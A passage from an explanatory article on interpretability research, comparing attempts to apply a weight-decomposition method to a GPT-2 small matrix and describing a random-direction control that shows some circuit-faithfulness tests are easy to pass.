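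Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had a similar difficulty with one matrix of GPT-2 small. VPD's loss on the final output improved slowly and levelled off before the decomposed model predicted text well enough for a fair comparison. They left that version out of their circuit tests and instead used one that learned to reproduce the matrix's own output. They too were proposing an alternative, which approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros.

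Both results cast doubt on whether the method works as well on larger models, at least when it is applied to one matrix at a time with the original loss. They don't contradict the measurements on the 67-million-parameter model, which neither group repeated. Training on local outputs may not be a simple remedy. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid it because they argue that an exact copy of a layer's activations would include interference that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

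A control by Yan and colleagues also shows that some circuit tests are easy to pass. They rewrote the GPT-2 matrix exactly, using randomly chosen perpendicular output directions, and then selected the parts that mattered most for tasks such as completing the sentences about Mary and John. Circuits built from these random parts could preserve the model's behaviour, and removing them could disrupt it, to the same degree as circuits built with the new method, although the random circuits needed more connections.
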